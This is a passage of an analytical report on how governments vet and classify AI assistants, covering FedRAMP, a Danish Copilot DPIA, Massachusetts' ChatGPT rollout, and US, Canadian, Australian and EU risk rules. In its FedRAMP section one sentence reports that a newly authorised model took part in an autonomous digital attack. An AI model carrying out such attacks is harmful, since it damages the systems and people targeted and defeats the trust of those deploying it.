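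### How FedRAMP clears cloud services

The US federal government checks suppliers' security evidence more formally than any other kind. GSA's Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) was set up in 2011 so that agencies could share one security review of a cloud service. Before then, each agency did its own.

In the process many products have followed, the company first hires an approved assessment firm to compare its service with federal security standards. An agency that wants the service then does its own review and authorises it. FedRAMP's staff examine the whole package and, if they accept it, list the service as authorised in an online marketplace. Other agencies can reuse the evidence, but each must still decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for its own data.

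This could take years, so GSA launched a faster route, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. It relies more on automated checks of a service's security settings and less on long written descriptions, and a company does not need an agency to sponsor its application. That August, FedRAMP gave priority to conversational AI services meant for everyday use by federal staff, provided they offered business features such as single sign-on and kept customers' data separate. A computer can repeat automated checks every day and catch a setting that someone has changed, but the checks cover only what someone has programmed them to test.

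A supplier can also add new models to a service that FedRAMP has already authorised. In August 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that agencies could use the GPT-5.6 models through the FedRAMP-authorised ChatGPT Enterprise. Weeks earlier, one of those models had taken part in an autonomous digital attack. An agency should treat the authorisation as evidence about the service that stores and carries its data, not about how each new model behaves, even though staff will see the same product name.

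### Who pays the assessor

The assessment firms are supposed to be independent, but the company under assessment chooses and pays them. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica showed how badly this can work when it investigated GCC High, the version of Microsoft's office cloud for sensitive government data.

FedRAMP began to review GCC High in April 2020, after an outside assessor and the Justice Department had reviewed it. Its reviewers asked for diagrams, starting with email, that showed how data travels between servers and where Microsoft encrypts it. Over three years they spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 detailed technical sessions, but never got the diagrams they had asked for. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023, then started again in 2024 with a new director and a new team. The second team finished reviewing only two of the many services in the package and reported a "lack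 of confidence in assessing the system’s overall security posture".

FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. Agencies had been free to use the product during the review, and by then several depended on it. In their summary, the reviewers cited the effect on those agencies as a reason to approve it.

A former FedRAMP reviewer said that Coalfire and Kratos, two assessment firms Microsoft had hired, privately admitted they could hardly get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share in confidence any criticism they were unwilling to put in an official report. People who had worked with the programme told ProPublica that these conversations exposed problems the government might otherwise have missed. The need for them also suggests that some official reports were less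 critical than the assessors' real opinions.

The organisations involved dispute much of this. GSA replied that paying assessors in this way "does not create an inherent conflict of interest" for professional auditors who meet their obligations, and that assessors should record any concern as a formal finding. Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and said Microsoft had submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required. Microsoft said it had provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had never sent it the 2024 team's criticism. Coalfire declined to answer questions.

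When clients pay their auditors, as GSA rightly says they do in many industries, a regulator needs enough staff to challenge weak audits. FedRAMP has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. GSA also told ProPublica that FedRAMP's job is to make sure agencies have enough information, and "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". An agency may therefore be mistaken if it takes authorisation to mean that someone in government has judged the service secure.

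Although the dispute over GCC High concerned an office cloud rather than AI, it matters for AI assistants because Copilot works inside Microsoft's office software and inherits much of its security. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares the recent discounts on AI tools to a "free" security upgrade that Microsoft offered federal customers in the early 2020s, and warns that such offers are never really free. The GCC High review shows one hidden drawback, which is that a product can become too widespread for reviewers to refuse.

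Outside assessment in the UK is more of a commercial market. In 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that more than 500 firms sold AI assurance, which means testing, auditing or certifying AI systems. In 2025 it set out plans to improve the quality of that market, beginning with professional standards for assessors. A public body relying on an assurance report should ask who commissioned it, what the assessor could see and which version of the product it covers. The body can avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a supplier pays for the assessment by hiring the assessor itself. A small council may struggle to afford this, but several councils that use the same assistant could share the cost.

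### The Danish assessment of Copilot

A secure assistant can still handle personal data unlawfully, and a DPIA should reveal this. *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), a 245-page assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot by Denmark's Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, is an unusually thorough example. Økonomistyrelsen runs the state's purchasing programme, and Statens It runs computer systems for about 42,000 users in ministries, agencies and educational institutions. They wrote the assessment as a shared starting point for all these bodies, each of which remains legally responsible for its own data. The second version is dated 23 February 2026, less than three months after the first.

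The two agencies had little doubt that they needed a DPIA. Under European guidelines, processing generally needs one if it shows two of nine signs of high risk. Copilot showed at least four: sensitive data, large-scale processing, information about vulnerable people and new technology.

#### What happens to the data

The assessment follows a request through the product, such as one a caseworker types in Word. Copilot looks for related material, such as emails, chats and documents, that the caseworker already has permission to open. Microsoft calls this step *grounding*. Copilot then sends the request and the material to a language model, returns the answer, and keeps the request and the answer in the caseworker's history.

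The product therefore relies on permissions the authority has already set, including any that are wrong. A folder of sickness records that everyone can open might go unnoticed for years, but Copilot could quote from it in reply to an innocent question about staffing. Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It require each authority to limit access to people who need it for their work, and to decide whether any data should be kept out of Copilot's reach.

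They assess three kinds of use:

- **General internal work**, such as summarising a report, drafting a speech or writing an Excel formula
- **Internal support**, such as answering an employee's question about holiday rules or accounting codes
- **Casework**, including draft letters and decisions about citizens, and personnel cases

Casework involves the most sensitive information. The two agencies expect Copilot to process civil registration numbers and details of people's health, politics, union membership and criminal offences. They do not expect it to process data about ethnicity or sexual orientation, although they accept that citizens may send an authority any kind of information.

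In casework, the caseworker can select the documents that Copilot will use, or Copilot can get access to a whole system and select them itself. It is harder to check the work when Copilot selects the documents, because the caseworker may not know which ones are missing.

#### Which risks it finds

The assessment rates eleven risks by likelihood and consequence, before and after the measures meant to reduce them. The table groups the risks by where they arise and lists some of the measures for each group.

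| Where the risk arises | Risks | Relevant measures |
|---|---|---|
| The authority's organisation | Nobody owns the risks; staff drift into new purposes; staff misuse the tool because they do not know its limits | Internal guidelines; limits on what Copilot may do and in which kinds of case |
| Copilot's answers | Hallucinations or bias lead to wrong decisions or advice | Data of the right quality for each use; treating output as a draft |
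| Staff reliance on the answers | Human review becomes a formality; decisions become automatic in practice; someone uses Copilot to profile people | No automated decisions or profiling under this assessment |
| Microsoft's role | Microsoft receives data unlawfully for training; web searches send data to unsafe countries; Microsoft changes its terms or functions | Feedback to Microsoft switched off; no web searches with personal data from case files; continuing audits; an exit plan |

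Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It conclude that authorities can lawfully use Copilot for the three kinds of work, and that effective measures reduce the overall risk to between low and medium. If the remaining risk had been high, they would have had to consult the Danish data protection authority first.

That conclusion depends heavily on what each authority does. Microsoft or an administrator can switch off a feature for everyone, but no setting can make caseworkers read draft decisions properly. In comments on the assessment, the data protection officer lists this dependence on organisational measures among the central risks, along with the possibility that decisions become automatic in practice.

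The two agencies did not ask citizens for their views. They reasoned that most of the processing has a basis in law, and that consulting nearly the whole population would be impossible or disproportionately difficult. Patients' or tenants' groups could still have commented on casework, where errors affect people outside the government.

#### How it deals with uses that staff invent

Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It could not list everything 42,000 people might do with Copilot, so they assessed broad kinds of work. Their assessment excludes criminal cases, asylum and similar immigration cases, children's cases and other cases about serious social problems, national health registers, certain defence matters, and a chatbot for citizens. An authority that wants to use Copilot for any of these has to add its own analysis.

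Each authority has to settle some matters itself, even for the permitted uses. Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It list nine that they could not settle centrally, including the legal basis for the authority's particular processing, how it will inform people and respect their rights, its rules for deleting data, and how it would stop using Copilot if a change made the processing unlawful. Connections to case systems outside Microsoft 365 need a separate assessment, and many authorities keep most of their case files in such systems.

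This division of labour is sensible. One team traces Microsoft's contracts and data flows, which would be wasteful for dozens of authorities to repeat, and each authority studies what only it knows. The arrangement also works well for small new uses, because an employee who thinks of a new way to summarise a published report is still doing general internal work.

The assessment deals less well with invented content in casework, because casework is such a broad category. It includes both a draft reply to a request for documents and a draft refusal of a benefit, but a mistake in the refusal could make someone lose their income. An employee might also start using the tool in ways the assessment doesn't cover without noticing. For example, the assessment covers using Copilot to prepare notes for a job interview, which is personnel administration, but asking it to rank the applicants could be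 profiling, which is not covered. Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It list this gradual spread to new purposes as one of their eleven risks, but they have to rely on each authority to notice when it happens.

### Resident data in Massachusetts

Massachusetts Governor Maura Healey announced in February 2026 that about 40,000 executive-branch employees would get ChatGPT. She said the state was the first to do this, but the Pioneer Institute's *Massachusetts State Government and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) disputed that, pointing to similar tools in Vermont, New Jersey, Maryland and Utah. The contract with OpenAI lasts three years and costs roughly $4.3 million a year, according to CommonWealth Beacon, a local news outlet. Staff who use ChatGPT may handle tax records, medical histories, driving records and benefits documents.

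After recent AI hacking incidents, the outlet went back to ask state officials how they were protecting resident data that passes through the assistant. In *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool*, Smith (2026) reported in October that the state considered the data safe and that advocates had concerns, while legislators were weighing new bills on privacy and AI.

Jason Snyder, the Massachusetts technology secretary, told CommonWealth Beacon that the contract requires OpenAI to keep the data in the state and forbids it to train models on the data. He said neither other users nor an employee's manager could see the employee's prompts. Agencies with regulated health data would get a separate workspace, which was still in development when he spoke. He also said the state does regular technical reviews to check that the protections work.

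Those reviews are the most important part of Snyder's answer, since a contract only records what a supplier has promised. A leak would embarrass OpenAI, as he also argued, but only after residents had lost their privacy.

The state's guidance, *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees*, says that ChatGPT's memory feature may keep details from earlier conversations, such as a user's preferences or role. A reviewer should check whether it could also keep a fact about a resident, and how an employee would delete it. The system also logs basic activity, but officials may look at the logs only through legal and administrative processes. This limit protects employees from surveillance, but together with the rule on managers, it makes it harder to find out what people use the assistant for. In the same guidance, the state invites employees to suggest new uses, which could provide some of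 this information if many of them reply.

The state's other AI projects give more reason for concern. The Shoestring's *Massachusetts’ AI program is more than meets the eye* (2026) reported on records of at least 40 uses of AI in state agencies. Officials withheld all details of 31. In the nine entries they released, the fields for privacy impact assessments were blank, although some of the tools process Social Security numbers or data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The blank fields do not prove that nobody did the assessments, but the technology department's spokesperson did not directly answer the question. He said the state had followed a rigorous and transparent process to choose its assistant.

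One of those tools transcribes phone calls about food benefits and writes a summary, which a caseworker can edit before saving it to the caller's record. It had handled about 400 calls by the time of the report. The benefits department said it notifies callers and lets them opt out, but it refused to publish the instructions used to generate the summaries, saying they were proprietary. A similar pilot for the state's Medicaid programme runs on the servers of Accenture, the consultancy that built it, and the state's assurances about a "walled-off" ChatGPT workspace do not apply to it. A resident who hears that the state's AI is secure cannot easily tell which system that means.

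Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* raises the same worry about governments more generally, that the public can see little of how AI models store and process its data. A bill published by the Massachusetts Legislature would recognise residents' right to know whether anyone keeps their information, shares it or uses it to train AI. That right would help a benefits claimant find out where her medical history went. To check whether a summary of her call was accurate, she would need to see the summary and have something to compare it with, but the state does not save full transcripts.

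### What the checks can establish

| Subject | What an agency can find out from these checks | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Where the supplier stores and processes the data | Whether an employee has pasted the same data into a different tool |
| Access | Which employees and companies can read it | Whether the assistant found the right documents for a particular case |
| Training | Whether the supplier has agreed not to train on it | Whether the model had already learned something false or biased |
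| Retention | How long the supplier keeps prompts and answers | Whether an error has passed from an answer into a permanent record |
| Performance | How the product did in the supplier's own tests, if the supplier reports them | Whether the summary of this tenant's complaint is right |
| Human review | Whether the agency's rules require a person to check the output | Whether the manager noticed that the summary left out the mould |
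| Purpose | Which kinds of use the agency has assessed | What staff will use the assistant for next month |

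## Classifying each use by risk

Once an agency has checked its supplier, it has to decide which uses of the tool need a full risk assessment. It could not write one for every prompt that staff type, and most prompts, such as the housing officer's request for meeting notes, would not justify the effort. Several governments have written rules for making this decision. The rules differ by country and can be based on how much an official relies on the AI's output, how much harm a wrong decision would do, or what the system was set up to do.

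### The US definition of high-impact AI

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) sets the US rule. It covers AI that federal agencies develop, use or acquire, so it applies to an assistant included free with an office suite as well as one bought through a tender. It excludes national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow its high-impact rules.

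OMB counts AI as high-impact if an agency decides or acts with the output as "a principal basis", and if the result has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

- a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- their access to critical government resources or services
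- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including valuable property and sensitive or classified information

A use has to meet both parts of the definition. An AI tool that picks the colour of a benefits leaflet may be the only basis for that choice, but the choice doesn't affect anyone's rights. An asylum decision has an enormous effect on the applicant, but an assistant that corrects the decision's spelling provides no basis for the outcome.

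OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact |
|---|---|
| Physical safety | Safety-critical functions of infrastructure and emergency services; movement of robots and vehicles; hazardous chemicals and biological agents; design and testing of equipment or public works; attack or active defence that could injure people |
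| Health | Diagnosis, treatment and patient risk assessment; medical devices; allocation of care under public insurance; control of health insurance costs |
| Policing and justice | Identifying suspects; forecasting crime; assessing the risk a person poses; decisions on bail, sentencing and parole |
| Borders and trade | Risk assessments of foreign nationals; sanctions and export controls |
| Public places, buildings and speech | Biometric identification of people in public; access to government facilities; limits on the reach of protected speech |
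| Benefits | Applications for critical services, benefits and loans; continued eligibility; fraud detection; penalties |
| Federal employment | Screening, hiring, pay, promotion, discipline and dismissal |
| Translation | Translation that is legally binding or that directly informs an agency decision |

Most of these categories describe work for narrow tools, such as matching faces. Benefits, employment and translation are different because much of the work is reading and writing, which a general-purpose assistant can readily do. A caseworker who pastes a Spanish letter into Copilot and acts on the English version may be using AI in the translation category without realizing it.

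Officials can contest the presumption in two ways. OMB applies it only to AI "that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action", so an official who doubts that the output is a principal basis can argue that the presumption does not apply. Where it does apply, "an appropriate agency official" can rebut it by sending the chief AI officer written documentation that the use does not meet the definition. OMB does not define "appropriate", so this official could be the manager who wants the tool. The chief AI officer need not approve the documentation first, but can overrule it at any time and must give it to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary.

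### What a high-impact use requires

An agency must apply seven minimum practices to every high-impact use:

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing | Test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results, and plan how to reduce the risks |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, benefits, data, costs and effects on privacy and rights; obtain an independent review; have someone sign to accept the risk |
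| Monitoring | Look for harmful effects and for changes in the system or in how staff use it |
| Training | Train and assess operators on the particular system and their use of it |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight and accountability suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and take their comments into account |

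An agency that buys an assistant cannot inspect the underlying model, so OMB lets the agency test it by querying it and studying the answers, or by giving the supplier test data and collecting the results. The independent reviewer must work for the agency and must not have helped develop the system. Hardly anyone at an agency helps develop a commercial product, so the second requirement rules out few reviewers, and even the employee who chose Copilot could meet it.

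OMB's rule on reassessment suits assistants better. An agency must reassess after a "significant modification", which includes a significant change in the AI's context, scope or intended purpose, even if the software stays the same. An agency would need to reassess an approved complaint summariser if a team started using it on benefit refusals. OMB also asks agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks, so ten teams that summarise similar complaints could probably share one approval.

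Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices for their high-impact uses or safely stop using the AI. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in or out where possible, and the agency should still apply the minimum practices where practicable. The exemption could cover many uses, since nearly 60% of those whose status agencies disclosed in 2025 were pilots or had not yet been deployed, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

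A chief AI officer, and nobody else, can also waive one or more practices for a particular application. The officer must first determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context, that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

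*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer has a much broader power and may now waive any requirement in its AI directive, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the directive provides for no independent review, public notice or expiry date. He said, "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the officer should still have to follow OMB's procedure before dropping one of the seven practices. The department's own prohibitions, including a ban on using AI for improper large-scale monitoring of individuals, have less protection.

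### The policy for everything else

M-25-21 also calls for a generative AI policy that sets out acceptable uses, safeguards and oversight. Agencies had 270 days, until 29 December 2025, to write one. OMB lists the policy among the things agency heads "must" do, but says agencies "should" develop it. OMB's table of required actions includes the policy, which favours reading it as a requirement. GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, has reported that the agencies it selected were establishing such policies while the requirements were changing.

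A generic use policy of this kind can require staff to check every answer an assistant gives, or forbid them to enter tax records into it. It may be the only AI-specific rule that applies to uses the agency does not classify as high-impact.

The label also affects what an agency has to report. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 20 common uses that an agency can report once for the whole organisation, including writing first drafts, summarising long reports, and transcribing or summarising virtual meetings and interviews. A high-impact use needs its own entry. Summarising a 60-page research report and summarising a 60-page benefit appeal look like the same function to an IT department, so they will end up in the same collective entry unless someone asks how each summary will be used.

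### How agencies have applied the label

Federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings counted 445 of them, or 12.3%, as high-impact. Most belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs, followed by Justice, Homeland Security and Energy, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies initially presumed that another 110 uses were high-impact, then decided they were not.

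The Biden administration had a similar label, for uses that affected rights or safety. Brookings matched just over 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies had given 207 of these the old label, and 175 of the 207 received the new one. The other 32 did not, including nine that the Justice Department used in law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses without the old label received the new one. The new definition evidently still covers most of the uses that the old one did, but the comparison leaves out anything that agencies adopted after the 2024 inventory. By the end of 2025, according to an OMB official whom FedScoop quoted, more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

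When the April deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done about it. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that Veterans Affairs had completed the nine risk-management fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department had paused or stopped every use that fell short. The Environmental Protection Agency had relabelled a records management system as not high-impact.

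The Energy Department did the same with two entries from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, one of which was Copilot for Microsoft 365. The change exempted Copilot from all seven practices. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions, so its reasons are unknown. Neither label could have been right for everything laboratory staff do with Copilot, since drafting emails is plainly not a high-impact use but an engineer relying on it to review the safety of a piece of equipment would be.

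Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. This figure covers only what agencies disclosed, and some may have done more. In December 2024, the CIO Council's *AI in Action* reported impact assessments for more than 80% of uses that affected rights or safety. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an agency could have finished its impact assessment but left another field blank.

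The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses. It backs loans to businesses, and OMB's benefits category explicitly includes loans, so one would expect the agency to have at least some uses to rule out. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the agency's inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses, an AI governance board and a generative AI strategy.

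Waivers have been very rare. The only one that FedScoop described was at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department had waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had classified that tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. Agencies may grant so few waivers because finding that a use is not high-impact removes all seven practices, while a waiver removes only the practices it names and must be recertified every year.

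### What counts as a principal basis

OMB never defines "principal basis". In a footnote to M-25-21, OMB accepts that AI can be part of a high-impact process without its output being a principal basis for the decision. But under the memo, a use can also be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency cannot avoid the high-impact label just by having a person approve the result, although what that person does may still matter.

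OMB wrote "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", so a decision can have more than one. If an official refuses a loan because of an AI summary and a credit report, both could qualify. Yet according to Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, many agencies have reasoned that a tool is not high-impact unless it makes the decision directly, which is a narrower test than OMB's.

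Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventories for Brookings, told FedScoop that even OMB's wording was "extremely narrow as a definition". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That question would be easier, and probably better for a narrow tool. For an assistant, though, it would cover almost every use, including the spelling check on the asylum decision, and an agency that had to apply seven practices to spelling checks would soon stop taking the practices seriously.

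### The hiring memo

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the federal government, gave the most detailed reading of the phrase so far. It wanted agencies to use more AI in recruitment, and believed many were holding back because they assumed any such use was high-impact. OPM complained in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that hiring took 87 days on average, against a target of 80.

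In OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), the test is what "in fact supplies the justification for the decision". If an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work, OPM considers that the official has supplied the justification and that the AI output is generally not a principal basis. It applied this test to the main stages of recruitment:

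| Task for the AI | OPM's usual answer | What would make the use high-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting job descriptions and announcements | Not high-impact | An official adopts the draft without substantive, documented review |
| Checking CVs against minimum qualifications | Not high-impact | Officials approve the output without reviewing the underlying record |
| Recommending which applicants to reject | Not high-impact | The official's recorded reason only restates the AI's reason |
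| Scoring or ranking candidates | Not high-impact | Nobody can trace the score to the scoring plan and the candidate's answers |
| Checking the file before a job offer | Not high-impact | The output influences the candidate's ranking, rating or eligibility |
| Analysing completed recruitment | Not high-impact | Someone reuses the analysis in a decision about an individual, which needs its own assessment |

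OPM consulted OMB, but these are not official OMB determinations, and each agency remains responsible for its own.

OPM's reading has good textual support, because OMB could have covered all AI that informs a decision and chose not to. OPM also requires more than human approval. The official must consult the whole application and justify the decision from it, and OPM tells agencies to treat the use as high-impact where officials merely approve what the AI produced. Other protections apply whether or not a use is labelled high-impact, including privacy rules, preference for veterans and the duty to show that selection criteria relate to the job. Anex-Ries, who criticised the memo, still described it in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) as generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions.

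He objected that AI can assess a candidate, summarise the application and make a recommendation without any of the minimum practices applying, even though these steps "pretty logically will have a pretty big bearing on an employment decision". He also pointed out that the high-impact label does not prohibit a use. OPM agrees, which weakens its complaint that the label holds agencies back, though the extra work could still deter a busy office.

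The conditions also take away much of the time that AI is supposed to save. Suppose 300 people apply for a job and an official needs ten minutes to read each application. Reading them all would take her 50 hours, while reading AI summaries at two minutes each would take ten. To keep the use out of the high-impact category, she has to go back to the full applications. Good references to the source documents might make her faster, but an agency that expects to save all 40 hours is planning to break OPM's conditions. Agencies face pressure to do so. In October an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

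The classification also depends on facts that an agency may stop collecting once it has classified a use. Monitoring and independent review could reveal that officials had stopped reading applications, but OMB requires them only for high-impact uses. OPM partly addresses this for CV screening by asking for sampling and quality assurance, and its model form commits the agency to reconsider the classification if an audit finds that the officials' review is not working as documented. OPM's reading seems reasonable for an agency that does all of this, since it would already be meeting a fair amount of the high-impact requirements. The reading is much less convincing for an agency that classifies its use as not high-impact and cannot show how its officials reach their decisions.

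### Canada, Australia and the European Union

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a federal department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses a system that makes or assists an administrative decision about a client. The assessment is a scored questionnaire about the decision, the people it affects, the data and the system's role. Riskier answers add points, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels, from Level I for decisions with little or no effect to Level IV for those with irreversible effects. A department that gets at least 80% of the available points for safeguards has its score reduced by 15%, which would move a system with a raw score of 54% from Level III to Level II. The level determines the department's duties. At Levels III and IV, for example, a person must make the final decision.

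With a scored questionnaire, officials don't have to argue about whether a tool's output is the principal basis for a decision, and two teams that give the same answers will get the same risk level. The result still depends on honest answers and on someone's judgment about how many points each answer is worth.

Australia combines a threshold with a rating. Its policy for responsible use of AI in government, in the version that took effect in December 2025, requires an impact assessment for certain uses, including those that could cause more than insignificant harm or materially influence an administrative decision. The agency rates each risk by its likelihood and consequence. It can stop there if the ratings are low, but otherwise it goes on to a full assessment, and high-risk uses need more senior oversight. "Materially influence" is an easier test to meet than "principal basis", because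 a summary can influence an official's decision even when she also has good reasons of her own.

Under the EU's AI Act, classifying a system's risk starts with its intended purpose. An annex to the Act lists high-risk purposes, and point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. A listed system is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence the outcome. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate personal matters such as health or finances.

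The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*, published in May 2026, cover these categories and include a section on benefits. According to the law firm Freshfields, human involvement cannot exempt a system from the high-risk category under the drafts, and the classification in their examples depends on whether the AI materially influences decisions about individuals.

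The Act puts most duties on the *provider*, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A public body that uses someone else's system is normally a *deployer*, with fewer duties. But if it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk, the law treats it as the provider. It would then have to run a risk management system, write technical documentation, check accuracy and security, and put the system through a conformity assessment, the formal procedure for showing that a product meets the Act's requirements. The original supplier generally has to help with information and access, unless it clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A supplier can put that statement in its terms, and a benefits agency that overlooked it could have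 to document a model whose internal workings it has never seen.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. For purposes listed in the annex, they now start on 2 December 2027, a date that Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. An agency that configures an assistant for benefits work now could therefore take on a provider's duties partway through its contract.

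### One benefit appeal under four sets of rules

Suppose a woman loses her disability benefit and appeals. Her 60-page file includes her letter, the original decision and two medical reports. A caseworker asks an AI assistant for a one-page summary and then decides whether to restore the benefit. The summary leaves out a consultant's remark that she cannot stand for more than five minutes.

For a US federal agency, this use falls under OMB's benefits category and is presumed high-impact. If the caseworker reads all 60 pages and uses the summary only to navigate the file, an official could rebut that presumption in writing. The reasoning in OPM's memo on hiring would also apply here. If she decides from the summary alone, the use is high-impact and all seven practices apply. Two caseworkers could therefore use the same product and prompt but need different classifications. Because the agency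 has to classify the process as a whole, it would be prudent to treat the use as high-impact unless it has evidence that caseworkers generally read the files.

In Canada, the department would have to complete the questionnaire because the summary assists an administrative decision. The directive would apply even if the caseworker also read the file, though that reading would count as a safeguard. Level II or III seems likely, because many claimants are vulnerable and the harm from months without income is hard to undo.

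In Australia, the result would depend more on the agency's judgement. The agency might conclude that a summary has no material influence on a caseworker who reads everything, or it might start the assessment and rate the risk as low. If the caseworker relied on the summary, the agency would struggle to avoid a full assessment, because an omission could cause someone to lose their income.

Under the EU's rules, there is a reasonable argument that a plain summary is preparatory work. The argument is weaker if the summary determines which medical evidence the caseworker sees, and it could fail if the assistant evaluates the woman's health and so profiles her. An agency that builds a custom agent to analyse appeals and suggest outcomes has probably given a general-purpose product a high-risk purpose, and would take on the provider's duties from December 2027. It is less clear that a single caseworker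 changes a product's intended purpose by typing an unusual request.

| Rules | The caseworker reads the whole file | The caseworker relies on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| US | Probably not high-impact, if an official documents why | High-impact |
| Canada | Assessment required; probably Level II or III | Assessment required; probably Level II or III, with a weaker safeguard |
| Australia | Possibly out of scope or low risk | Full assessment likely |
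| EU | Probably not high-risk if the assistant only prepares the file | Harder to exempt; high-risk if the assistant evaluates the claim |

The US classification changes most between the two columns because it depends on what the caseworker does after she sees the summary, which the agency may never record. The EU classification depends more on what she asks the assistant to do. If she added "and does she still qualify?" to her prompt, the assistant would be evaluating eligibility, the purpose described in point 5(a). The US classification could stay the same, as long as she still read the file and reached her own conclusion.

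## Why an assessment of one task fails for a tool with many tasks

A caseworker can move her use of an AI assistant into a higher risk category by adding five words to a prompt. Her agency might need several weeks to assess the new use, and may never learn of it. Relins and Birks examine this gap between how quickly a use can change and how long it takes to assess in policing, where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty, but they expect it in other public services too. They argue that the usual ways of showing that an AI tool is safe depended on how engineers built narrow tools, and that these methods stop working when staff can put a tool to a new use without anyone building anything.

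### What the makers of a narrow tool have to do first

Suppose a police force wants a tool that flags emergency calls about domestic abuse. Its engineers first have to decide what counts as domestic abuse and collect thousands of labelled calls. If the tool misses 80 of the 1,000 abuse calls in a test, its miss rate is 8%, and the engineers can compare miss rates between groups of callers. They can also change one detail of a call at a time to see which details trigger the flag. Because the tool produces only a flag, it is clear that the call handler is still responsible for deciding whether to send an officer.

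This work covers accuracy, bias, explainability and accountability, the four properties that Relins and Birks find in most guidance on AI safety. The engineers would have to do much of it even if they had no interest in safety, because they could not train the tool otherwise. The findings also help other forces that buy a tool for the same task. Narrow tools can still be unsafe, and Relins and Birks cite several biased ones from criminal justice. But researchers could find those biases because each tool had a defined task on which to measure it.

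With a general-purpose model, the call handler could paste in a list of calls and ask which ones sound like domestic abuse. She would have an answer in seconds, even though nobody had defined abuse, labelled any calls or measured the model's errors. Relins and Birks call this a "structural inversion" because safety work that used to be part of building a tool is now optional.

### How each property becomes harder to check

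Two good summaries of the same incident can differ in every sentence, and a summary can be bad even if every sentence is true, because it leaves out an important fact. Relins and Birks conclude that most open-ended writing has no agreed standard to count errors against. They point to tests by Rein (2025), who gave models programming tasks because software can check code automatically. Much of the code that passed the checks was still unfit for use, and prose is harder to check than code. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute also said that evaluations could not yet give confident assurance that a system was safe.

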